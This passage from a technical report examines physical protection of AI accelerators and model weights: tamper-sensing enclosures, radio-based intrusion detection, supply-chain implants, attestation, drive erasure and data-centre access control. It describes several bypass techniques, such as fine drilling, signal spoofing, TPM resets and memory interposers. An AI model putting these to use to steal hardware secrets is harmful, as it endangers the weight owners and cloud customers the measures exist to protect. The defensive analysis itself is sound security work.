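| 2 | An opaque enclosure that shows evidence of tampering, with seals or pick-resistant locks on any covers |
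| 3 | A strong enclosure or hard coating; erasure of unprotected secrets when someone opens a cover or door; protection against probing through vents; protection or testing for abnormal temperature and voltage |
| 4 | Detection and erasure whichever side the intruder comes from; active protection against abnormal temperature and voltage; protection against fault injection |

Two products certified under the previous version, FIPS 140-2, illustrate the difference between levels 3 and 4. Staat and colleagues describe a level 3 HSM from Amazon Web Services with a hard metal case, a removable cover and a switch that triggers erasure. IBM's 4767, a level 4 expansion card, is surrounded by a mesh and has voltage and temperature sensors. Someone drilling through the side of a level 3 case might avoid the switch, but a level 4 enclosure should detect the drilling. Petrie and Aarne counted four level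 4 devices on sale in 2025, from IBM and Private Machines.

The levels apply only to the device that holds the keys, not to the server around it, so a cloud company can truthfully advertise level 4 key storage while model weights are in plaintext in an ordinary accelerator nearby. The HSM has to release either a decryption key or the decrypted data before the accelerator can compute.

The FIPS levels are also unrelated to RAND's SL1 to SL5 scale. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues requires at least FIPS level 3 for devices that encrypt traffic between sites, but sets no FIPS level for accelerators.

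### Envelopes that generate their own key

An enclosure can also protect a key without battery power if the key comes from the enclosure itself. Manufacturing differences give every mesh slightly different electrical properties, which nobody can copy exactly. Engineers call an object with such properties a physical unclonable function (PUF).

*The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (2022) describes a module that, at start-up, measures the capacitance (ability to store charge) of the tracks in its mesh and turns the results into a key that decrypts its other secrets. The module does not store this key, so an attacker cannot read it while the power is off. Drilling through the mesh changes the capacitances and destroys the key.

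Capacitance also changes slightly with the environment, so the module needs an error-correcting code to produce the same key each time. Suppose a mesh gives 100 values, and a hot day changes up to 5 of them while a drill hole changes 20. With a code that corrects up to 10 errors, the module could produce the key on a hot day but not after the drilling. But if a finer drill changed only 8 values, the code would correct them and the attacker could still obtain the key.

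Published designs are small. Götte and Scheuermann describe one with more than 30 separate tracks. They expect it to give very strong protection, but it needs expensive measuring circuits and can cover only a limited board area and component height.

These envelopes suit equipment that is often switched off, whereas an AI server runs almost all the time. Once the server has started, the weights are in memory, and drilling through the envelope stops the next start but doesn't erase anything. Petrie and Aarne write that deriving the key might take seconds, while some attacks require a response within milliseconds. They also note that the key passes through wires and registers whenever the module derives it, so the design must prevent anyone from reaching those wires without destroying the envelope.

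*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests continuing to measure the enclosure after start-up. A server that did this would still need a way to erase its working memory when a measurement changed.

### Monitoring a server's interior with radio waves

A foil mesh around a whole server would be expensive and easy to damage. Staat and colleagues instead put two antennas inside the metal case, one to transmit and one to receive. The received signal depends on how the radio waves reflect off everything in between, so inserting a needle, moving a cable or opening the lid changes it.

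Their system measures the signal's strength at 500 frequencies between 2 and 9 gigahertz. At each frequency, it compares the current strength a with the strength b that it recorded when the server was known to be intact:

d = 1 − 2ab / (a² + b²)

The value of d is 0 when the two are equal and 0.2 when one is twice the other. The system averages d over all the frequencies and raises an alarm when the average passes a threshold.

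The researchers tested it by having a robot insert needles through holes in the lid. The longest test ran for ten days on a Dell rack server whose processor alternated between idle and full load. Detection improved when they ignored the 30 per cent of frequencies that varied most in normal operation. In *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025), Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues later tested the idea in a desktop computer, adding a panel of 64 small reflectors that software can switch to change the path of the radio waves.

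The table gives detection rates with the threshold set just high enough to avoid false alarms in the recorded data.

| Test | Needle diameter and depth | Needles detected |
|---|---|---|
| Running server, laboratory instrument | 1 mm, 40 mm deep | 114–116 of 117 positions |
| Running server, radio chips costing under $5 each | 1 mm, 40 mm deep | 90–108 of 117 positions |
| Desktop computer, 7 gigahertz of bandwidth | 0.3 mm, 20 mm deep | All 250 positions |
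| Desktop computer, 20 megahertz, fan on, random panel settings | 0.3 mm, 20 mm deep | 23% |
| Desktop computer, 20 megahertz, fan on, tuned panel | 0.3 mm, 20 mm deep | 77% |

The server results cover only the 117 of 170 possible needle entry points that the antennas reached well. Radio waves are also weak close to metal walls, so the underside of the main circuit board would probably be a blind spot. Detection is also slow. The laboratory instrument took about a quarter of a second per measurement and the prototype averaged ten measurements, so a needle could be in place for about 2.5 seconds before the alarm.

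Fans were a particular problem in the desktop computer. Shaygan Tabar and colleagues first set the threshold with the fan off. When they turned the fan on, 83 per cent of measurements on the untouched computer raised an alarm. They then tuned the panel to cancel the fan's effect, which cut the false alarm rate to 2.4 per cent, but 20 per cent of needles still went undetected. At that rate, measuring once a minute would raise about 35 false alarms a day.

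A more sophisticated attacker could build a copy of the computer, work out how a needle will change the signal, and transmit a correction that hides the change. The panel also helps against this attack if its settings are secret and random, because the attacker then does not know which correction to send.

### A mesh that rotates

Götte and Scheuermann's inertial HSM uses a spinning coarse mesh instead of a finer one. The mesh is a cage of ordinary circuit boards that turns around a stationary computer, and an accelerometer on the cage detects any braking. An attacker has to either slow the cage, which triggers erasure, or work on it while it spins.

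Moving with the cage is not an option for a person. The acceleration at a distance r from the axis is

a = ω²r

where ω is the speed of rotation in radians per second. At 500 revolutions per minute, someone half a metre from the axis would experience about 140 times the force of gravity, so the attacker would need to build a robot. The weak spot is the axis, where the mesh hardly moves and where the stationary computer's cables have to come out.

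The prototype shows that cheap parts can detect braking and pass power and data to the rotating cage. Its accelerometer tests used a version without the mesh's vertical strips, so they do not measure how well the mesh would detect a drill. A cage around a full rack would have to be at least 1.3 metres wide. At 500 revolutions per minute, its edge would move at about 125 kilometres per hour in an aisle where technicians work.

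### Proposals for AI accelerators

The most detailed published proposals for enclosing AI chips come from work on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG), which would let AI developers prove how they use their accelerators, such as to show compliance with a treaty. A small processor would check the workload and be open to outside audit, and a secure enclosure would stop the accelerator's owner from interfering. The suspected attacker therefore has possession of the hardware, as does a cloud operator that a customer distrusts.

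Petrie and Aarne argue that an enclosure guarding against data theft should erase all data and keys and report the intrusion. If the owner might want to escape restrictions on future use, it should disable the accelerator permanently, for example by sending a damaging voltage through it. *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (BSides Las Vegas, 2025) describes tests of explosive destruction on an old Nvidia P100. Explosives bring obvious safety and legal problems. Destroying the chip would also destroy its permanent identity key, which is stored in fuses that zeroization cannot clear. Revoking the key's certificate would instead leave the key in place but untrusted, so a false alarm would not destroy the accelerator.

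The company TamperSec is developing enclosures for AI hardware, according to a recruitment post by jonathan h. The post advertises protection against changes as small as a nanometre, which is a promotional claim rather than a test result.

An enclosure's boundary can be anywhere from a single chip package to a whole building, and its position determines which links still need encryption.

| Boundary | Plaintext it can protect | Links that leave it | Main difficulty |
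|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator package | Computing cores and HBM | PCIe and NVLink | Heat has to pass through the barrier |
| Server | Also the CPU and host memory | NVLink between servers, and the network | Many cables and pipes in a small space |
| Rack | Also links between its accelerators | Network | Frequent repairs |
| Building | Everything on site | Connections to other sites | Staff work inside it |

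A larger enclosure is quicker to design because it doesn't have to fit one particular chip. But it has more surface where a flaw could go unnoticed, and an intruder who defeats it gains access to more accelerators.

### Heat, cables and repairs at rack scale

A Blackwell B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, and this heat has to leave through the enclosure. If the barrier lies between the chip and its cooler, it adds a temperature difference of

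ΔT = P·t / (k·A)

P is the power, t the thickness of the barrier, k its thermal conductivity and A its area. A plastic mesh foil 0.1 millimetres thick, with a conductivity of 0.2 watts per metre per degree, would create a temperature difference of about 375 °C over 16 square centimetres of silicon, which would destroy the chip. A ceramic barrier of the same thickness with a conductivity of 150 would add only half a degree, but someone would have to build reliable sensing tracks into it.

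The alternative is to put the cooler inside the enclosure. For air cooling, Petrie and Aarne suggest a metal-coated foam that lets air through but blocks a straight path for a probe, with radio sensing to detect any change in the foam. For liquid cooling, they suggest a closed loop inside the enclosure that passes its heat to a second loop at the boundary. Coolant would then not need to cross the enclosure wall, but the heat exchanger would have to handle about 120 kilowatts in a rack of 72 accelerators.

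Liquid cooling might help radio monitoring by removing some fans, but water absorbs radio waves at these frequencies, and pumps cause vibration. The metal trays in a rack also block radio waves, so each tray would probably need its own antennas. Nobody appears to have published a test on a liquid-cooled rack.

An enclosure around each server would need openings for the high-speed NVLink cables that connect it to the rest of the rack. An intruder could exploit these openings, and the links would need encryption. An enclosure around the whole rack keeps these cables inside and leaves far fewer connections to protect.

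Repairs may be the hardest problem. If 5 per cent of accelerators failed each year and technicians replaced each one separately, they would open a 72-accelerator rack about 3.6 times a year. A company with 10,000 racks would have about 99 openings a day. Petrie and Aarne suggest sealing each rack with spares inside, but about 13 of the 72 accelerators would have failed after four years. They think using spares would be easier in Nvidia's racks, where the accelerators connect through central switches, than in Google's TPU grids, where one failed chip disrupts the routes between others.

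If technicians open the rack, they need to erase its secrets first and reset the alarm afterwards. A foil mesh cannot be closed again, but a radio system can record a new reference. A malicious operator who can reset the system alone could therefore open the rack, install a probe and record the altered interior as normal. To prevent this, someone the customer trusts would have to inspect the rack and approve the reset.

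### False alarms across 10,000 racks

Suppose a cloud company has 10,000 protected racks, and each has one false alarm in ten years. The number of alarms per day is

10,000 ÷ 10 ÷ 365 ≈ 2.7

Even if each rack raised only one false alarm every ten years, this company would have to investigate about 1,000 a year. If there were also one real intrusion a year, only about one alarm in 1,000 would be genuine. Guards would soon assume that each alarm was false, and an intruder could exploit that.

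Each alarm also stops work. A training run on 1,000 of these racks would lose one rack every three or four days and might have to restart from its last checkpoint each time. If the weights are also in encrypted storage and their key is in an HSM elsewhere, staff can inspect the rack and load the model again. If the rack held the only copy of the key, a false alarm would leave the stored weights permanently unreadable.

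To reduce the total to one false alarm a month, each rack could have only one about every 830 years. Adding sensors can make this harder. Petrie and Aarne suggest several independent sensors that can each trigger the response, so that an attacker cannot succeed by disabling one. With five such sensors per rack, each with one false alarm every ten years, the company would have almost 14 false alarms a day. Responding only when two sensors go off together would prevent most of these, but an intruder who set off only one would go undetected.

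Published tests are far too short to establish such low rates. If a system has no false alarms in T days, the 95 per cent upper limit on its true rate is about 3/T per day. The ten-day test by Staat and colleagues is therefore compatible with a rate as high as one false alarm every three or four days. They also chose the threshold to suit the data. Demonstrating a rate below one false alarm per rack in ten years would take about 30 rack-years without a false alarm, for example 360 racks running for a month.

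### Erasing a key and erasing HBM

An HSM can erase a 32-byte key in far less than a millisecond. Overwriting plaintext in HBM takes longer, but not as long as its size suggests, because the memory is so fast. A B200 has 183 gigabytes of usable memory and can move about 8 terabytes per second, so the minimum time is

183 × 10⁹ ÷ (8 × 10¹²) ≈ 0.023 seconds

An H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory and a bandwidth of about 3 terabytes per second would need about 0.027 seconds to overwrite that memory. A rack of 72 B200s holds 13 terabytes, but the accelerators can all overwrite their memory at the same time. Starting the overwrite would add some delay, particularly if software had to stop other work first.

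The bigger difference between erasing a key and overwriting HBM is the equipment that must still work when an intrusion is detected. A small battery and a simple circuit can erase a key. Overwriting HBM requires power for the accelerator, a working memory controller and a command that the attacker cannot block. The command should not depend on the server's ordinary software, which a dishonest operator controls. Running a 120-kilowatt rack for one more second takes about 33 watt-hours. Many laptop batteries store more than that, but delivering it in one second requires a much more powerful battery.

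If an attacker cuts the power before overwriting starts, plaintext in HBM probably fades within seconds at normal temperatures, so the attacker may not get the data. An attacker who keeps the accelerator running while blocking the erase command is a greater danger.

Encrypting HBM would make it much simpler to respond to an intrusion, because the accelerator could make terabytes of data unreadable by erasing one key. The enclosure would still have to clear plaintext from the computing cores and caches, and any unencrypted data from host memory.

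### The SL5 requirement for plaintext

Thiergart and colleagues require tamper protection for all accelerators that handle the most valuable models. It must cover every place where confidential data are in plaintext, not just the root of trust. A small secure chip with its own mesh would therefore not be enough if the weights in the HBM beside it were unprotected. Their draft leaves the choice of mechanism to a risk assessment. They expect detection but list zeroization only as a possible response.

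No commercial accelerator appears to meet this requirement. Nvidia has not documented any mechanism in Blackwell that detects someone opening the package and then erases HBM, and its published security features for the newer Rubin racks do not include one. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) found that current commercial GPUs lack tamper-evident ways to record how their owners use them. Cloud companies that design their own accelerators may have undisclosed protections.

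Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge the gap and list as an open question whether suitable accelerators will be available in time for SL5 facilities in 2028 or 2029. Petrie and Aarne estimated that manufacturers would need roughly one to four years from the start of active work to add new security hardware to all leading accelerator designs. Even if manufacturers started at the end of 2026, the hardware would arrive too late for those facilities if the work took four years.

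## Hardware tampering in supply, repair and disposal

A tamper-responding enclosure protects a server only once it is sealed, and it also protects any malicious part already inside. Before sealing, the server's chips, boards and cables pass through many companies. Later, technicians replace parts, and eventually someone takes the whole machine away for disposal.

| Stage | Who has access | What they could alter or take | What it could expose |
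|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | The chip company's engineers, suppliers of ready-made circuit designs | A hidden circuit | Anything the chip later handles, including keys and plaintext weights |
| Manufacture | Chip factories, board assemblers, staff who load firmware and keys | Circuits, components, firmware; copies of identity keys | Later customer data; forged attestation if a key leaks |
| Shipping | Carriers, warehouses, customs officers, intelligence agencies | Added components, altered firmware, swapped parts | Later customer data and weights |
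| Installation | Technicians and contractors | Interposers, cables, management passwords | Traffic on host memory and links |
| Repair | Technicians, the manufacturer's repair centre | All of these, plus removed drives and memory modules | Data already on the server |
| Disposal | Recyclers, resellers, waste handlers | Drives, boards, accelerators | Stored weights, logs, passwords and permanent identity keys |

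A new server contains no customer data, so tampering before installation helps a data thief only if it goes undetected in every later check. Identity keys are an exception, because they are already worth stealing in the factory. *Caliptra*, CHIPS Alliance's open root-of-trust specification, warns that eavesdroppers could steal a chip's secret while the manufacturer is setting it up, but leaves factory security to the manufacturer. By the time a server is repaired or disposed of, it contains customer data, which a thief can steal just by taking a part.

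IAPS considers components made in China especially risky. It recommends that Western governments identify which of these components AI data centres depend on, then move production to more trusted places. It adds that products made elsewhere may also be vulnerable. Moving a factory changes which government can put pressure on its staff, but the boards still need to be checked.

### Four kinds of alteration

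A malicious circuit is part of a chip's silicon. An added component is a separate part attached to a board, cable or connector. Altered firmware is changed code on a genuine part. A counterfeit is a part sold as something it is not, such as a used chip relabelled as new. Most counterfeiters want money rather than data, but their parts may lack the security features the buyer paid for.

| Alteration | Checks likely to find it | Checks likely to miss it |
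|---|---|---|
| Malicious circuit | Comparing images of the chip's layers with its design, which destroys the chip | Firmware checks, board X-rays, most functional tests |
| Added component | Visual inspection, X-rays, electrical measurements | Firmware checks, if the component changes no code |
| Altered firmware | Signature checks, measured boot, reading the storage chip | Visual inspection and X-rays |
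| Counterfeit part | Cryptographic identity checks; material and electrical tests for parts without keys | Firmware checks on the rest of the server |

Malicious circuits inside a chip are the hardest kind of tampering to find and to carry out. *SoK* (Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor, 2024), a review of attacks on circuit boards, notes that features on a board are between a hundred and a million times larger than those in a chip. An attacker can alter a board with a soldering iron, but altering a chip requires understanding a design that may have more than a billion transistors. The review recommends that designers treat each chip as trustworthy and protect everything that leaves it, so that an attacker has to target the chip itself.

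That advice doesn't help if the attacker works at the chip factory. Thiergart and colleagues warn that a backdoor added during manufacture could bypass every other security mechanism. In their SL5 draft, they ask buyers to test a sample of accelerators before accepting a delivery, to confirm that the host cannot read protected memory, that attestation works and that the chip rejects unsigned code. These tests would catch a missing or broken feature, but probably not a circuit that stays inactive until it receives a particular 64-bit number. Trying every such number at a billion a second would take about 585 years.

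### Interception in transit

The best-documented cases of hardware tampering in the supply chain come from the United States. In December 2013 the German magazine Der Spiegel published the ANT catalogue, a leaked list of surveillance devices available to US intelligence agencies. According to Harrison and colleagues, agents installed some of these devices by interdiction, or intercepting equipment on its way to the customer. In 2014 the journalist Glenn Greenwald published an internal NSA newsletter describing how staff diverted shipments of servers and routers, installed implants, repackaged the equipment and sent it on.

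One device in the catalogue used a server motherboard's debug connector to install malware. Another sat inside a network socket, where it could record traffic and add its own, and a third used an expansion slot to reach the computer's memory. Security researchers later built working versions of several devices in a project called the NSA Playset. The technology is therefore credible, and so is the method of delivery, but the documents are older than today's AI servers and do not cover the theft of model weights.

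### Bloomberg's report of implanted chips

In October 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese spies had added chips to the American company Supermicro's server motherboards at the factory, rather than in transit. Almost 30 US companies were affected, including Apple and Amazon, according to an excerpt in Firmware Security's *Bloomberg* (2018). EnterpriseTech's *Supermicro* (2018) reports that, according to Bloomberg, Amazon had found a chip "not much bigger than a grain of rice" in 2015. The chip allegedly attacked the baseboard management controller, which administrators use to run a server remotely.

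The companies denied it in unusually specific terms. Apple (2018) said that it had never found malicious chips in any server, had never contacted the FBI about such an incident and was not under a gag order. Its best guess was that the reporters had confused the story with a 2016 incident, in which it found an infected driver on one Supermicro server in a laboratory. PYMNTS's *DHS Believes Apple, Amazon Denials Over Chinese Server Hacks* reports that Amazon also said it had found no evidence of malicious chips or modified hardware. CyberScoop's *DHS, Apple push back on Bloomberg supply chain story* reports that the US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre both said they had "no reason to doubt" the companies.

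Hardware inspection and traffic scans both support the denials. Supermicro (2018) told customers that an outside firm had examined a "representative sample" of its motherboards, including the type shown in the article, and found no malicious hardware. Reuters identified the firm as Nardello & Co. in *Super Micro says review found no malicious chips in motherboards* (Menn, 2018). Apple told Congress that its security tools constantly scan for the outgoing traffic an implant would produce and had found none, according to iMore's *Did China hardware-hack Supermicro servers used by Apple and Amazon?* (2018). Traffic scans can cover every server but miss an implant that sends no traffic. Inspection can find such an implant even when it is switched off, but only on the boards examined.

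Bloomberg did not retract the story. In a follow-up, Robertson and Riley (2021), in *The Long Hack*, described three separate events:

- In 2010 the US Department of Defense found thousands of servers sending military network data to China because of code hidden in the chips that handled start-up.
- In 2014 Intel traced a breach to a server that had downloaded malware from a supplier's update site.
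- In 2015 the FBI warned several companies about an extra chip on one manufacturer's equipment.

Only the FBI warning concerns an added component. The Pentagon case would involve altered firmware, and the Intel case was a network attack that needed no physical access. Even if all three accounts are accurate, two of them provide no evidence about whether anyone implanted chips.

Bloomberg's follow-up cited 14 former law enforcement and intelligence officials, as quoted in *Chinese Supply-Chain Attack on Computer Systems* (Schneier, 2021). Hackett was more sceptical in *Bloomberg's 'big hack' sequel only raises more questions* (2021), noting the heavy use of anonymous or second-hand sources and asking why none of the alleged chips had appeared in public. Nobody seems to have produced one since. Schneier had already called the attack plausible but probably not real in *That Bloomberg Supply-Chain-Hack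 Story* (2018). He argued that somebody would have published a photograph if spies had implanted chips on a large scale, and that spies had easier and less obvious ways to put a backdoor in network equipment.

The claim of mass implants at Apple and Amazon is unproven, and the public evidence is mostly against it, but the technique is feasible. Harrison and colleagues describe a prototype by the researcher Trammell Hudson that changed the management controller's firmware as it travelled from the storage chip to the processor. Anyone who read the storage chip afterwards would find the original firmware. Hudson argued that a capable state could fit such a device into the space of an ordinary resistor.

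### Signed firmware and measured boot

Hudson's attack worked because the management controller ran any code it received. Signed firmware closes this gap by having the controller check the code's signature before running it. An implant's size and position do not affect this check, because it happens after any implant on the board could have changed the code.

The first start-up code and the key for checking signatures have to be inside the chip. Microsoft's original Xbox instead sent its first start-up code and a secret key across the circuit board in plaintext. Microsoft assumed the links were too fast for amateurs to record, but hackers recorded the data and published it. In the Xbox 360, Microsoft moved the first code into the CPU. Attackers still found mistakes for years, but Harrison and colleagues know of no board-level attack on the final version. They reviewed more than fifty attacks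 on many kinds of equipment and concluded that careful design would have prevented most of them.

Signed firmware can still be an old version with a known flaw. Measured boot, which supplies the fingerprints for attestation, lets a remote verifier reject outdated versions. This check is only as reliable as the component that stores the fingerprints. Many servers use a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small separate chip on the motherboard. Someone with access to the board can reset the TPM without resetting the CPU and then send it the fingerprints of approved software, which the TPM accepts because it does not check the sender. By default, most TPMs also send secrets to the CPU unencrypted, including the keys that unlock drives.

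### Open and cloud-built roots of trust

Putting the root of trust inside the processor or accelerator it protects removes those exposed wires. Caliptra is a design for such a root of trust that chip makers can build into CPUs, GPUs and TPUs. CHIPS Alliance (2025) lists AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia as its founders. It gives each chip an identity, measures the firmware and signs the results. It also measures settings, such as whether somebody has turned on debug access that exposes customers' data.

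The chip's circuit design and firmware are public, so outsiders can look for flaws. In 2023 Microsoft hired NCC Group (2023) to review them under a security programme of the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares hardware designs. However, an open design does not prove that a factory built the chip unaltered. The specification covers probing of the package's external pins and fault injection from outside, but not attackers who open the package.

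Google and Amazon add their own security chips to their servers. Google's Titan chip sits between the processor and the chip that stores the start-up firmware, and checks the firmware before the server may start. It also gives the server a cryptographic identity. In Amazon's Nitro system, a security chip on the motherboard keeps the main CPU from rewriting firmware, while a controller on a separate card verifies the firmware at start-up. Both designs let the cloud company rely less on server manufacturers. A customer who distrusts the cloud company gains much less, because that company designed the chips that check the firmware.

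A separate security chip also leaves wires that an attacker can reach. CHIPS Alliance states that a reasonably skilled physical attacker can bypass the chip's checks with an interposer, for example by showing the chip good firmware while sending the processor something else. This attack fails if the processor checks signatures itself.

### How components authenticate each other

SPDM, the protocol that Nvidia's driver uses to identify a GPU, can also identify network cards, drives and other components that contain a processor. The exchange works much like GPU attestation, with the server as the verifier. The component has to prove that it holds its private key, so a copied certificate is not enough. It also signs fingerprints of its firmware. The server and the component can also agree on session keys, which they can use to set up link encryption on PCIe.

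This detects a counterfeit without a valid key, and altered firmware if the component's root of trust is intact. It detects one genuine component swapped for another only if the operator keeps a list of the exact devices that belong in each server.

Many parts, including ordinary memory modules, power regulators, simple cables and connectors, have no private key and cannot sign anything. Harrison and colleagues therefore recommend using cryptography wherever both sides support it, and physical tamper detection for the rest.

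### A passive interposer

If a technician fits a passive interposer between a memory module and its socket to record data, the customer's attestation report will not show it. The interposer does not change the firmware, so every fingerprint still matches and every signature is valid. SPDM checks also pass, because the CPU, the GPU and the network card are all genuine.

A newer root of trust would not detect the interposer, because measured boot takes fingerprints only of code and settings. Encryption can make an undetected tap nearly worthless, as it does on PCIe, but TEE.fail showed that current host memory encryption does not.

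Until server CPUs have better memory encryption, inspectors have to find the interposer. A device that plugs into a memory socket raises the module above its neighbours, so an inspector with a photograph of the correct layout should notice it. Finding one built into the module or hidden under the socket would probably require X-rays.

### X-rays, electrical tests and seals

X-rays show wiring inside a board and parts hidden between its layers. Computed tomography combines many X-ray images into a three-dimensional one, which separates layers that overlap in a flat picture. The inspector must then decide whether an unexpected shape is an implant, a poor solder joint or a harmless change by the manufacturer. Slides from Sandia National Laboratories recommend comparing each board with one known to be good, called a "gold standard", because this makes inspection quicker and more reliable.

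Electrical tests check for an added device's effect on signals. Attaching anything to a wire, even a passive interposer, changes the wire's capacitance and the way signals reflect along it. Temperature and normal manufacturing differences also change these measurements, and Harrison and colleagues found no comprehensive study of how large those differences are. Research teams mostly test their methods on examples they chose themselves, so it is hard to predict how well a method would detect a carefully built implant.

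Both approaches depend on an untampered reference. If a factory has added an implant to every board of a model, the reference contains it too, and the comparison shows no difference. The buyer can avoid this by comparing the board with its design files, but has to get those files from the company that may have been compromised.

Seals on crates and server lids are much cheaper. They can show that somebody opened a server in transit, provided the recipient checks serial numbers the sender supplied separately. They do not protect against tampering before the server was sealed. The SL5 draft calls for physical inspection of critical hardware before first use and periodically afterwards, since even a thorough inspection on arrival cannot detect what a technician installs later.

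### How many boards to inspect

Detailed X-ray inspection takes time, so a large buyer will usually inspect only a sample. If k of N boards are altered and the buyer inspects n chosen at random, the chance of including at least one altered board is

P = 1 − C(N − k, n) / C(N, n)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. When n is a small share of N, this is close to 1 − (1 − k/N)ⁿ.

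Suppose a buyer receives 10,000 boards, of which 100 are altered, and inspects 300. The chance that all 300 are clean is about 0.99³⁰⁰, or 5 per cent, so the buyer has a 95 per cent chance of inspecting at least one altered board. The table compares this with smaller attacks and with an inspection that recognises an implant only half the time.

| Altered boards among 10,000 | Chance of finding one if inspection never misses | Chance if inspection misses half | Perfect inspections needed for a 95% chance |
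|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95% | 78% | About 295 |
| 10 | 26% | 14% | About 2,600 |
| 1 | 3% | 1.5% | 9,500 |

Sampling therefore works well against a factory that alters boards in bulk but poorly against an agency that intercepts a single crate. The buyer must also choose boards at random, because a supplier that knows which ones the buyer will inspect can make sure those are clean.

By the same calculation, if 300 randomly chosen boards are all clean, up to 1 per cent of the delivery could still be altered, at 95 per cent confidence. Supermicro's letter does not give its sample size, so readers cannot work out the equivalent figure. Its result is fairly strong evidence against widespread implants but weak evidence against implants in a few boards meant for one customer.

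### Apple's process for Private Cloud Compute

Apple checks every server instead of a sample in Private Cloud Compute, the service that runs AI requests too large for its phones and computers. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes these steps:

1. At the factory, staff list the server's components and take high-resolution images of them.
2. They seal the server and activate a switch that detects tampering.
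3. When the server reaches the data centre, several Apple teams check it again and compare data from independent sources, while an observer from outside the company monitors the process.
4. Apple issues a certificate for keys that depend on a unique secret in the server's Secure Enclave, the security processor inside Apple's chips.
5. A customer's device refuses to send data to any server without a valid certificate.

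Apple records each server before shipment and can use that record as a reference, which should make interception in transit easier to detect. An implant added before the images were taken would also appear in the reference, so Apple would have to find it by comparing the server with its design. Apple has the necessary design files because it designs both the chips and the servers, but a cloud company that buys finished servers would have to negotiate for them. Apple has not said what its imaging can resolve or how often it misses an implant.

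Apple assumes that a small, sophisticated attack could still get through, so it also tries to limit what one altered server can learn. The system that distributes requests receives no information in them that identifies the user, and a relay run by another company hides the user's network address. Only a few of the servers can read any given request. If 1,000 servers shared the work equally, one altered server would process 0.1 per cent of requests. It would process about four requests a year from someone who sent ten a day, but the attacker could not choose that person in advance.

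Spreading requests across servers does not protect model weights. Every server that runs a model on its own has a complete copy of the weights, so a thief who wants the model needs to alter only one of these servers.

### Repairs and returned parts

A repair gives an attacker a reason to open the server and an explanation for any change an inspector later notices. The operator can reduce the risk by moving work to another server, erasing the keys and cutting the power before a technician opens the machine. A second person can watch the repair and compare the finished server with its recorded layout. Replacement parts need the same checks as new ones, particularly since a warranty replacement may be a refurbished part that another customer returned.

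Component authentication can reject parts the operator has not approved, but it can also block legitimate repairs. Harrison and colleagues note that phone makers who tried to authenticate spare parts came into conflict with right-to-repair laws. A data centre can avoid some of this conflict if the operator, rather than the manufacturer, decides which certificates a server accepts.

Engineers often need debug access to find out why a server failed. Apple left remote shells and debugging tools out of its Private Cloud Compute servers, so its staff cannot use them to view customer data during a fault. Caliptra allows debug states that give an engineer full access to the chip, but requires the owner to remove or protect all secrets first. The chip's attestation includes its debug state, so a customer can refuse to use a chip left in one.

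An accelerator returned to the manufacturer still contains its permanent identity key, as a stolen one would, and it goes to a laboratory with the tools to open chip packages. The operator should have the old certificate revoked before the accelerator leaves the building, and a repaired accelerator should receive a new certificate before it handles data again. Caliptra supports renewable identities partly so that the new owner of a second-hand chip does not have to rely on the previous owner's certificates.

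### Erasing and destroying drives

Drives are the easiest parts to steal data from after disposal because they keep data without power. To prevent this, an operator can overwrite a drive, destroy the key to its encrypted contents or destroy the drive itself.

Overwriting is slow and, on flash drives, incomplete. Overwriting a 30-terabyte drive at 3 gigabytes per second would take about 2.8 hours. Flash drives keep spare storage and move data around to spread wear, so an ordinary overwrite can leave old copies in places the server cannot address. The drive's built-in erase command should cover those places, but the owner has to trust the drive's firmware to do it properly. A failed drive may not accept any command, even though its memory chips are still readable.

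Cryptographic erasure, which destroys the encryption key, avoids these problems if the operator encrypted the drive from the first write. Private Cloud Compute does this at every restart. The Secure Enclave creates new random keys for the data volume and does not save the old ones, so nobody can read what the server wrote to that volume before the restart.

Model weights are harder to protect by erasing encryption keys, because the operator usually wants to keep using the weights. If many drives share one key, or a backup system holds a copy, anyone who obtains the key elsewhere can still decrypt a drive after its server's copy is erased. Each drive therefore needs its own key, and the operator has to know where every copy of that key is. Encrypting data in the CPU before it reaches the drive also protects it from malicious drive firmware, which would receive only ciphertext.

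Physical destruction is worth adding for drives that have held valuable weights, because a thief could keep the encrypted data for years and later steal a forgotten copy of the key. The method has to suit the drive, since strong magnets erase magnetic disks but not flash memory, and a shredder built for large disks may leave whole flash chips intact. An operator who returns failed drives under warranty can't destroy them, so contracts for AI servers should let the customer keep them.

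Besides their drives, servers have small flash chips in their management controllers, network cards and motherboards. These chips may contain passwords, network settings or logs, and a recycler who resells a board passes on any that remain.

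## Controlling access to the building and proving where a server is

Tapping a memory bus, measuring emissions or probing a chip usually requires getting close to the server. A well-guarded building can therefore prevent attacks that the hardware cannot. But cloud customers never see the building, so they need another way to check whether their server is inside it.

### Time, privacy and equipment

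An intruder at a server needs time, privacy and equipment. Each building control mainly reduces one of these.

| Control | What it mainly reduces | How an attacker might get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Fences and separate zones | Time, because guards can detect an intruder earlier | Get a job with access to the inner zone |
| Interlocking doors | Time, by keeping out people without a valid pass | Use a valid pass |
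| Escorts and two-person presence | Privacy | Recruit the second person |
| Locked racks | Time at machines the technician has no reason to open | Wait for a genuine repair |
| Searches and device bans | Equipment | Disguise the device as a spare part |
| Cameras | Privacy | Work where the camera cannot see the circuit board |
| Alarms and guards | Time | Enter with permission, which sets off no alarm |

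Interlocking doors form a small chamber in which the second door opens only after the first has closed. This stops an intruder from slipping in behind an employee and lets guards hold a person inside while they check that person's pass.

The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues takes its alarm response times from US rules for intelligence facilities. Guards must respond within five minutes if secret material is in the open, or within 15 if staff lock it in approved containers whenever the room is empty. A running AI server holds plaintext all day, so the five-minute limit seems the better fit. The TEE.fail attack took about 15 minutes, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual. A burglar who set off an alarm on entry would run out of time under the five-minute limit but might just finish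 under the 15-minute one.

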